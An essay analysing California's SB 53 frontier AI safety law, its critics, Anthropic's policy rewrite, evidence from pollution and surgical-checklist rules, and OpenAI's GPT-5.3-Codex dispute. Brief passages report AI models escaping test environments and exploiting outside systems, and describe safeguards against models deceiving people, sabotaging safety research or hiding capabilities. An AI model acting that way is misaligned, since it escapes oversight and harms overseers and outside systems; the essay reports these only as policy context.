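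These benefits depend on somebody reading the documents, and on the documents being accurate and comparable. The Assembly committee warned that companies' reports vary so much in detail that some models can wrongly appear safer than others. The expert group added that readers may mistake a risk assessment for an assurance of safety. SB 53 doesn't require companies to run the same tests or present the results the same way.

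Google and OpenAI also published their warnings before any California law required them to. The examples show that such documents can be useful, but not that a legal duty to publish them is necessary. Anthropic answered in its letter to the Assembly committee that competition could push companies to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. On that view, the law matters most if a company would otherwise stop publishing.

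### What the paperwork costs

Writing a framework and a report for each new model takes some work, but neither Chamber of Progress nor Lehane estimated how much. The most specific figures are for the government's costs. California's Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff, according to the California Senate's floor analysis of the bill.

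The cost of complying is unlikely to be crushing for a large company. As a rough estimate, suppose it needs ten more employees, each costing $300,000 a year. The total, $3 million, is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.03 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. The real cost could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to threaten either business.

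However, staff time may be scarcer than money. The few people who can run the biological tests may also have to write about them just before a release, as at the hypothetical Larkspur. The law could then reduce how much testing a company does, even though complying costs little.

The trade groups also worried about security. The California Chamber of Commerce coalition compared publishing details of a developer's cyber defenses to a bank posting a map of its security cameras online. This was a reasonable objection to the early draft, which required a detailed description. The final law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" cybersecurity, allows redactions for security, and keeps the summaries of risks from internal use confidential. The coalition welcomed some of these changes but still wanted broader protection.

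### Can a duty be both trivial and crushing?

Critics have called SB 53 both mere paperwork and a threat to innovation. These claims are compatible if "mere paperwork" means that the law does little good, since a form can take a thousand hours to fill in and achieve nothing. They conflict if both are about the effort of complying, so a company that already publishes a safety framework and a report on every model can't consistently claim that the law adds little to its work and that complying is unbearable.

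Even a small task can be a large burden for a small company. Hiring ten more employees is a minor expense for a company with thousands, but it would increase the staff of a 20-person startup by half. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem through its revenue threshold.

A task can also become burdensome if a company has to repeat it. If 50 states each required a slightly different report, a company could spend more time adapting the report than writing it. The R Street Institute column cites 1,000 AI-related bills introduced by states, but that figure covers every kind of AI bill, including ones that never passed. The three frontier safety laws share much of their text, so companies can reuse most of the work. This could change if more states pass laws with conflicting definitions.

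Finally, an easy form can become expensive if one mistake in it stops a project, as in the CEQA example. SB 53 does not let opponents stop a project this way. A more plausible worry is that compliance takes time away from testing, and a company could support this claim by showing which tests it canceled.

Supporters of SB 53 face the same tension in reverse. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, but also have "an important impact" on safety. Both can be true if some companies don't follow those practices or would otherwise abandon them. The law would then be most burdensome for the companies where it did the most good, so a complaint from one of them that a duty was onerous would not show that it was useless.

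### What the critics would prefer

The critics don't agree about the fourth premise, that no better rule is available. Some want no new rule, and the R Street columnist comes close to this view. Others object mainly to having each state make its own rules. OpenAI, Chamber of Progress and the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, preferred a uniform federal approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom risks alienating Big Tech and Agriculture ahead of 2028*. Their objection leaves open what the rule should require.

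A third group would regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz criticized SB 53 for "regulating how the technology is developed", Tech Policy Press reported. If a criminal used a model to commit fraud, for example, the state would prosecute the criminal but impose no special duties on the model's developer.

Ball (2025) doubts that policing how AI is used would be enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical AI system that enables 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue every case, while the developer, which might have blocked all the frauds, could escape consequences. Policing uses also does little about a model that escapes its developer's control before any customer has used it.

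Rules about uses can also involve a lot of paperwork, though they are often proposed as the lighter alternative. Some require every business that uses AI for certain purposes to assess the risks in advance. Ball made the box-ticking critique of this type of rule, complaining that "simply adding more paperwork" avoids the question of what responsible use looks like. He wanted regulators to develop objective, quantitative standards instead.

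Another option is to make developers pay for harm after it happens. The Chamber of Progress analyst's phrase "tangible harm" seems to suggest this approach. But Lehane warned California against liability rules that would drive small developers out of the state, and Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse by customers. He notes that people who lose money to a telephone scam can't sue the phone company.

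Ball proposed a system of private regulators instead. A government commission would license several private organizations, each of which would write safety and security standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers it certified. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

Suppose a scammer uses a certified developer's model to empty a retiree's bank account. The retiree could sue the scammer, but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped from an internal test.

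Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a regulator's license for ignoring violations, and every company that the regulator had certified would then lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Ball acknowledges that this penalty is blunt. It could be hard to use, because revoking one license might suddenly expose several major AI companies to lawsuits, including some that had done nothing wrong.

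The proposal contradicts the fourth premise. Ball believes a better rule is available, and his would be stricter than SB 53 in one important way, because outsiders would check developers every year against standards the developers had not written. He also did not conclude that California should do nothing in the meantime. He told Transformer that SB 53 would not ease the public's main concerns about AI, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

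The proposal's main weakness is that it is voluntary. A careless developer that doesn't expect to be sued could stay out and avoid the audits. The retiree would also give up a possible source of compensation. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers could then still be sued over the billion-dollar disasters that SB 53 covers, but they would have less reason to join.

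## The safety argument for stronger rules

Safety campaigners who criticize SB 53 describe it in much the same way as the trade groups do, but they conclude that lawmakers should ask more of AI developers. Their argument also has four premises:

1. The law makes developers write documents and lets them choose what the documents promise.
2. A document that a developer writes and judges itself does not show that the risk is low.
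3. The risk is serious, because a single failure could kill many people.
4. A better rule is available at an acceptable cost. It could add outside verification, minimum standards or consequences for harm.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should keep the duty and build on it.

The trade groups would accept most of the first premise and hold a view close to the second, but the safety critics' version of the second claims less. A hygiene log may make a cook more careful even if it doesn't let customers tell whether the kitchen is clean. A safety critic can therefore value the log and also ask for an inspector. Someone who wants to abolish the log has to argue that it does too little good to be worth keeping.

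The two arguments differ on whether a better rule is available at an acceptable cost, and what counts as acceptable depends on how serious the risk is. For example, an outside audit that cost $5 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster by half a percentage point. Chamber of Progress, which called the risks "hypothetical", would presumably doubt that any audit could do that. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is already several percent would find it easier to believe.

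### Four gaps in SB 53

In its November 2025 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether Congress should copy SB 53. The group called the law "a good first step for transparency" but listed four things it lacks.

The law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises, so the group expected enforcement only in "fairly egregious cases".

It also sets no minimum standard, so a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, whose ban on risky releases had not yet been removed.

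The third gap is that SB 53 gives no official the power to step in during an emergency. Suppose a developer called Larkspur releases a model in January and discovers in March that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If Larkspur's safety framework doesn't commit it to act, it can leave the model on sale without breaking the law.

Finally, the group thought a federal version of SB 53 would be too hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise the law when the technology changes, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the change. The group therefore wanted a federal agency with the power to change which developers the law covers and what they must report.

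This last objection applies only to a federal law. The other three also apply to California, although the group did not argue that California would be better off without SB 53. It quoted Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by scoring the law, SB 53, against ten principles, and described what it provides as "disclosure of intent". The score was low partly because the principles call for verified compliance and SB 53 doesn't require verification. But "disclosure of intent" is a fair description of a safety framework.

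### What safety researchers call the problem

Few safety researchers use the phrase "box-ticking", but some have raised similar concerns. Michael Dickens, who wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, wrote in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026) that requiring companies to publish and follow a framework might lead them to write "toothless frameworks". *Scaling AI Regulation*, a LessWrong post by a specialist in AI law and governance, asks whether there is a version of AI regulation "that wouldn't be performative". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said in 2026 that he had called Anthropic's voluntary framework "empty". A reader whose reply appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so.

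Dickens worried that because a broken promise can now bring a penalty, a company's lawyers have a reason to replace "we will withhold" with "we will consider withholding". Dickens was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the benefit of making companies keep their promises.

Other researchers doubt that even a sincere framework can show that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, and that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the safety group SaferAI, rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from such industries. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compared AI with construction,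 where a builder can estimate the worst that could happen if a bridge collapses. AI developers, by contrast, talk of outcomes as extreme as human extinction and disagree heavily about them.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warned that safety cases for AI could become what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion. They did not accuse AI researchers of wanting this, but they objected that most proposed safety cases are made just before release and argue that tests of the finished model found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues wanted AI developers to start the safety case before training and keep revising it until they retire the model.

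In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the main public document should be a risk report instead of a safety case. He predicted that developers would write bad safety cases and that their staff would become less likely to look for evidence of danger. A risk report collects the evidence about how dangerous a company's models are and discusses the biggest problems with how the company handles them.

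Haddon-Cave made a similar proposal after the Nimrod crash, to rename safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to badly made safety cases, which engineers have complained about for years. Nobody in this dispute wants developers to stop documenting risk, but they disagree about what the author of the document should try to prove.

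### Anthropic's retreat from fixed commitments

Some safety researchers think strict public commitments can damage the work they are supposed to guarantee. The best-documented example is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

Earlier versions of the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each level. They implied that Anthropic would pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready, although an escape clause allowed it to relax the safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the new version drops the pause. The new version also adds a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

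Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic would have had to protect its models from government-backed hackers once they reached the next capability levels. He thought this was impossible in the time available without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years, so anyone at Anthropic who judged that a model had reached such a level would have triggered a crisis for the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models were not that capable. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he didn't want it to keep working under that pressure.

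He also described how staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording and ignore its purpose. Anthropic put so much effort into a few prominent security measures, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems, that he worried it had neglected many small improvements that would have protected it more broadly.

Yet Karnofsky's post also contains some of the best evidence that such policies can work. He believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He also helped write a public report on these safeguards, and found that the company learned where it was weakest by collecting the information. Later, when colleagues suggested loosening a safeguard, people often pointed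 out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

Karnofsky blamed the harm to safety work on rigid commitments made before anyone knew whether they were achievable or wise, not on outside scrutiny. He favored outside review of the new Risk Reports but was cautious about requiring it soon, because few organizations have both the expertise and the independence to do it. The February policy required outside review only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer.

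His account suggests that when a law attaches a heavy consequence to a developer's own unfavorable findings, the developer has a strong reason to assess itself favorably. One solution is to remove the consequence, and another is to have someone else do the assessment. Anthropic mostly chose the first, while the safety argument favors the second. Williams and Freund warned that until outside review becomes routine, Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They still came to view the rewrite fairly positively, because they preferred honesty about its limits to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept.

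Anthropic may also have dropped the promise because it was inconvenient. Karnofsky, who defended the decision, works for Anthropic, and the promise could have cost the company a great deal. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by the policy analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The promise may have been badly designed as well, and SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping it.

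Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Having two documents could lead to the kind of detachment Meyer and Rowan described, with one for the authorities and another for the engineers. Or it could let the company set ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. Someone would have to compare both documents with what the engineers do to find out which.

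### The case for disclosure first

Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously defend SB 53's approach. A large coalition, including AI safety groups, supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The defenders' best argument is that governments don't yet know enough to write good standards.

The expert group that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 made this case in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group argued that the science of testing AI models is immature, and recommended policies that generate evidence for later decisions. Companies would publish risk assessments that show what they already know, whistleblowers would reveal what the companies leave out, and incident reports would show what goes wrong after release.

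In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. For example, a legislature could require every developer to pass a certain biology test and find two years later that the test has little to do with making weapons. A disclosure duty is less likely to go out of date, because companies can report on whatever tests they currently use.

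Some dangers come from how a company behaves rather than from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of an insider who sabotages safety-critical systems. Testing the company's latest model wouldn't reveal this, so a regulator has to ask about the company's procedures.

Disclosure rules can also cover companies that would not volunteer the information. Anthropic was publishing detailed risk assessments before SB 53, but xAI had drawn criticism for secretive safety testing. An article in Lawfare pointed out that the law applies to both.

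However, the expert group recommended more than disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted the group's report to criticize SB 53, including the sentence "Transparency alone is insufficient", which introduces a call for independent verification. SB 53 follows the "trust" half of the group's advice much more closely than the "verify" half. Singer and his coauthors wrote that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. After they finished work on the guide, one of them joined Anthropic and another joined the state office that receives reports under SB 53.

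The two sides therefore disagree more about how long to wait than about where the law should end up. Waiting makes sense if the disclosures will soon settle questions that lawmakers can't answer now, but Anthropic's experience suggests they may not. In May 2025, it introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make certain weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a developer with full access to its own models can remain uncertain for that long, a legislature that reads only the published summary may never get clear enough evidence to act.

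### Is a weak rule worse than none?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, warned that weak rules could make the industry's behavior look legitimate while business continues as usual, a scenario it called "as harmful as no regulation itself". It was especially concerned about a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from demanding more. It wanted outright bans on the worst abuses, testing before release, limits on companies' use of personal data, and stronger antitrust enforcement.

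A weak rule could do harm by using up the political will for a strong one. Dickens called this "regulation fatigue", in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some. A weak rule could also have the opposite effect, because a politician who has voted for a small rule may find a larger one easier to support. Dickens found the evidence inconclusive. The most rigorous study he found was a 1983 review of psychology experiments on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and legislatures may not behave like the people in those experiments.

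A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk give companies a reason to avoid the subject. This could discourage a chief executive from speculating in an interview. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak rule reduces safety. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as giving medical advice. Both can invest in safety. A regulator requires the second company's product to reach a minimum safety level. The rule backfires when the final product is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

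Suppose the product would have reached a safety level of 60 without a rule, and the regulator sets the minimum at 50. The first company knows that the second must now bring the product up to 50 however little the first does, so it does less safety work and leaves the rest to the second. The second company stops at 50. In this model, a minimum of 60 or more can't make the product less safe.

SB 53 is a different kind of rule because it applies to the company that builds the general-purpose model and because it sets no minimum level of safety. The result is more of a problem for regulating only the businesses that use AI, an approach that some of SB 53's industry critics prefer.

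Events since SB 53 passed give some support to both sides. Illinois went further than SB 53 by adding yearly audits, while New York cut a stronger bill down to match it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies in California had already weakened SB 53 itself.

California then moved toward stricter rules. In 2026, Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors. On November 18, his administration recommended that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These recommendations, which are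 not yet law, would fill the gaps in verification, standards and emergency powers that Americans for Responsible Innovation had identified a year earlier.

Supporters of a first step would expect this sequence, but it doesn't show that SB 53 led to the recommendations. The governor's office justified them by pointing to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Those incidents might have led to the same proposals even if SB 53 had never passed. The law may still have helped by giving the state some experience, since officials writing the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports.

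In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) answered critics who opposed the RAISE Act and hoped for a better federal law. He argued that they needed to describe the better law and have reason to think Congress would pass it. This test is useful for anyone deciding whether to reject an imperfect law. Safety campaigners can describe a law stronger than SB 53, but in September 2025 they had little reason to think California would enact one, given Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Dickens reached a similar view. He would rather campaign for strong rules, but he pointed out that supporting SB 53 took nothing away from a stronger bill, because no stronger bill was competing with it.

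The answer changes if the weak law prevents anyone from passing a stronger one. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal regulation has raised this concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described preemption of state laws in far more detail than the risk measurement methods, thresholds or outside assessors the system would depend on. If Congress had adopted SB 53 as the national standard in November 2025 and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits the following July.

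## Whether process rules change what companies do

Trade groups and safety campaigners both doubt that legally requiring a company to write a safety plan makes it safer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show whether it prevents rare disasters. But factories and hospitals have worked under similar rules for much longer, and researchers have measured pollution and patient outcomes under those rules.

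### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to control their toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes and write its own goals and procedures, but the laws didn't limit pollution or require particular equipment. A furniture maker might find during its review that workers leave a tank of solvent uncovered overnight, and buy a lid, which an inspector who had never seen the workshop wouldn't have thought to require.

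*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those that had to plan with those that didn't. The plants under planning laws made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce waste at its source, for example by replacing a chemical instead of treating its waste.

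The comparison group matters because pollution may fall for other reasons. If releases fell by 15 percent at plants that had to plan and by 10 percent at the others, for example, only the difference of 5 percentage points could be attributed to the laws. Even that difference could be misleading if the 14 states took other steps against pollution at the same time, such as hiring more inspectors. A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in when states started their pollution-prevention programs and how those programs worked. It also found strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases.

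A more awkward problem is that the plants reported their own figures, and had to report a chemical only above a certain quantity. If the threshold were 10,000 pounds, a plant that went from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could stop reporting, and its recorded pollution would drop to zero although it polluted almost as much as before. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) summarized research on this effect from the same project as Bennear's study. In Massachusetts, up to 40 percent of the recorded decline in releases may have come from plants dropping below the threshold. Using the reports to sort plants into four groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could have put a plant in the wrong group 45 percent of the time.

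This is good evidence that target-chasing, or something indistinguishable from it in the data, can distort a disclosure rule. It doesn't cancel the main result, because at least 60 percent of the Massachusetts decline had some other explanation, and the planning laws also seem to have changed what plants did to prevent waste.

The same project modeled when planning rules are likely to be cheaper than ordinary regulation for the same reduction in risk. Planning rules did better when companies differ greatly from one another, when the risk is hard to measure, when a regulator would need a lot of information to write specific rules, and when the size of the risk is uncertain. The last three describe frontier AI well. But when a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether the rule is working. Bennear could at least add up pounds of chemicals, while nobody has a comparable figure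 for how close an AI model came to helping someone make a virus.

### The surgical checklist

In surgery, the same kind of checklist seemed to prevent nearly half of deaths in one study but had no detectable effect on deaths in another.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team confirms some aloud before anesthesia, others before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that everybody knows about any allergies, and that no sponge is missing. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

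Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 percent to 7 percent.

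Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 percent to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 percent to 3.82 percent. Chance could explain both changes. Yet the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations.

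Opponents of mandates could easily overstate this result. A fall of 0.06 percentage points is about 6 fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, or more than 60 lives saved over the three months if the checklist caused it. The study's margin of error runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. The Ontario data therefore rule out anything close to a halving of deaths, but are compatible with a benefit most hospitals would welcome.

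The results may have differed because Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing what the boxes described. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader, support from its managers, training, and information about where its care had been falling short. Ontario required no formal team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some kind of educational program. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, didn't believe the compliance figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

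His suspicion is plausible, because a later hospital audit found compliance with the checklist that existed almost entirely on paper. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading* reports that patients' notes showed 100 percent compliance, but observers who watched the operations initially found 3.5 percent. A single audit is weak evidence of how common the problem is, and nobody watched Ontario's operating rooms in the same way.

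Another possibility is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. About 60 percent of the procedures there were outpatient ones, and a fifth were on the eyes, where deaths are rare. But when Urbach and colleagues looked at inpatients separately, their death rate fell only from 1.71 percent to 1.58 percent, which could again be chance. Similarly, in the eight-hospital study, the death rate at hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9 percent to 0.6 percent, which was a smaller fall than in poorer countries and wasn't statistically significant either.

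The eight-hospital study may also have overestimated the effect. It had no comparison group, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. At one hospital, teams were already completing all six measured safety steps for 94 percent of patients, and that figure did not change after the checklist was introduced. Complications there still fell from 11.6 percent to 7 percent. The drop could be due to better communication, since the checklist also required briefings that the researchers could not measure, but it could also be due to being studied or to luck.

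Neither study assigned the checklist at random, so neither can show how much of any change the checklist caused. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) sets out both sides of the debate among researchers. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had helped design the checklist, pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell 39 percent under a mandatory program that gave hospitals careful support. There was no similar fall among patients who didn't have an operation. England had ordered hospitals to use the checklist without that support, and they documented it at very high rates but used it inconsistently.

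David Urbach and Justin Dimick answered that the striking results tend to come from selected hospitals. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent at hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist program, but there was no overall effect across the state. Hospitals that finish such a program might have improved anyway. Haynes and Gawande accepted much of this but replied that even motivated teams need a tool. Nobody in the debate wanted to abolish the checklist, and Urbach and Dimick wanted hospitals to keep it because it helps people work together.

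The Scottish result, if it holds up, suggests that a required procedure doesn't have to become a ritual. The support that came with the order seems to explain the difference between Scotland and England. SB 53 looks more like the English version, because it orders companies to follow a procedure and leaves them to report that they did. The comparison is loose, though, because experts wrote the surgeons' checklist, while each AI developer writes its own.

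### Which companies keep their promises

SB 53's most demanding duty requires large developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. American factories have made similar promises about air pollution. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which factories kept them, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act.

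Facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves when the authorities were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

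Managers' motives may explain why close watching helps and explicit threats don't. A factory that volunteers probably has managers who already care about the problem, and inspections help them win arguments with colleagues who would rather save the money. If a factory signs up to avoid a fine, it may do only enough to avoid it. The study can't fully separate these explanations because threats weren't assigned to factories at random.

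A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinized them less. Both effects were strong at facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. This counts somewhat against the false-reassurance complaint, since regulators apparently didn't relax just because a company with a bad record had made a promise. But those regulators had years of inspection records to consult, and California has no such records for AI developers.

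Based on these findings, SB 53 will probably work best at the companies that need it least, unless someone starts checking whether companies keep their promises. The law lacks the close surveillance that was associated with kept promises. It also extends the duty to developers that would never have volunteered, whose promises deserve the least trust.

### What developers had promised before the law

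A company that follows its safety framework perfectly still achieves little if it promised little. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* tried to measure how much companies had promised by scoring the frameworks of twelve that had pledged, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish one. Six other companies that made the pledge had not published a framework.

The 65 criteria, borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, what it does about them, and who inside the company is responsible. A framework could score from 0 percent, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent on each criterion. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored each section, and two others then reviewed all the scores.

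Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Almost none promised to look for kinds of danger they hadn't already thought of. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

These scores are low, but the test is very demanding. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational, and an industry this young could hardly match nuclear power. The "peer ceiling", which combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, is easier to interpret. Suppose one company scores 80 percent for security and 10 percent for governance, and another scores 20 and 60. With equal weights, they average 45 and 40, but a company that matched the higher score in each area would average 70. For the twelve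 real companies, the ceiling was 54 percent, three times the median score. Companies could therefore promise much more by adopting what others in the industry already do.

The scores have serious limits, most of which SaferAI points out itself. They measure what a company commits to in writing, so they underrate careful companies that write little and overrate careless ones that write well. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, so a company can earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high to catch anything. The results depend heavily on what the assessors choose to count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place.

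The study's most telling evidence is xAI's handling of Grok 4. In July 2025, xAI released the model without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests, even though it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. The draft had also included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

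Under SB 53, a large developer that released a model today without a report summarizing its risk assessments would break the law, whatever its framework said. But it could still remove an inconvenient threshold from its framework, because the law places few limits on such changes.

Procedures have sometimes affected what companies released. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Frameworks are supposed to have this effect, and Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's work on such safeguards also suggests that they can. But most of this risk management was voluntary, so it doesn't show that a legal duty will make a reluctant company take its procedure seriously.

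SaferAI's scores could later help show whether process rules change what companies do. The current scores cover promises that companies made mostly before anyone could fine them for breaking one. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed, so it could score the same companies again and compare the results. If the law makes companies more careful, firm commitments should become more common. If Michael Dickens is right that penalties encourage toothless wording, companies should write "may consider" more often and "will" less often.

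### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a public argument began over whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. In effect, OpenAI was treating the model as capable of helping someone do significant damage through cyberattacks.

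The framework calls for special safeguards when a model's cybersecurity risk is high. They are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. If the accusation is true, OpenAI broke a promise that California law now required it to keep.

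OpenAI denied this. It said that the framework required the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this kind of autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

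The critics objected to both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

To assess the model's autonomy, OpenAI had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show the model lacked this ability, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

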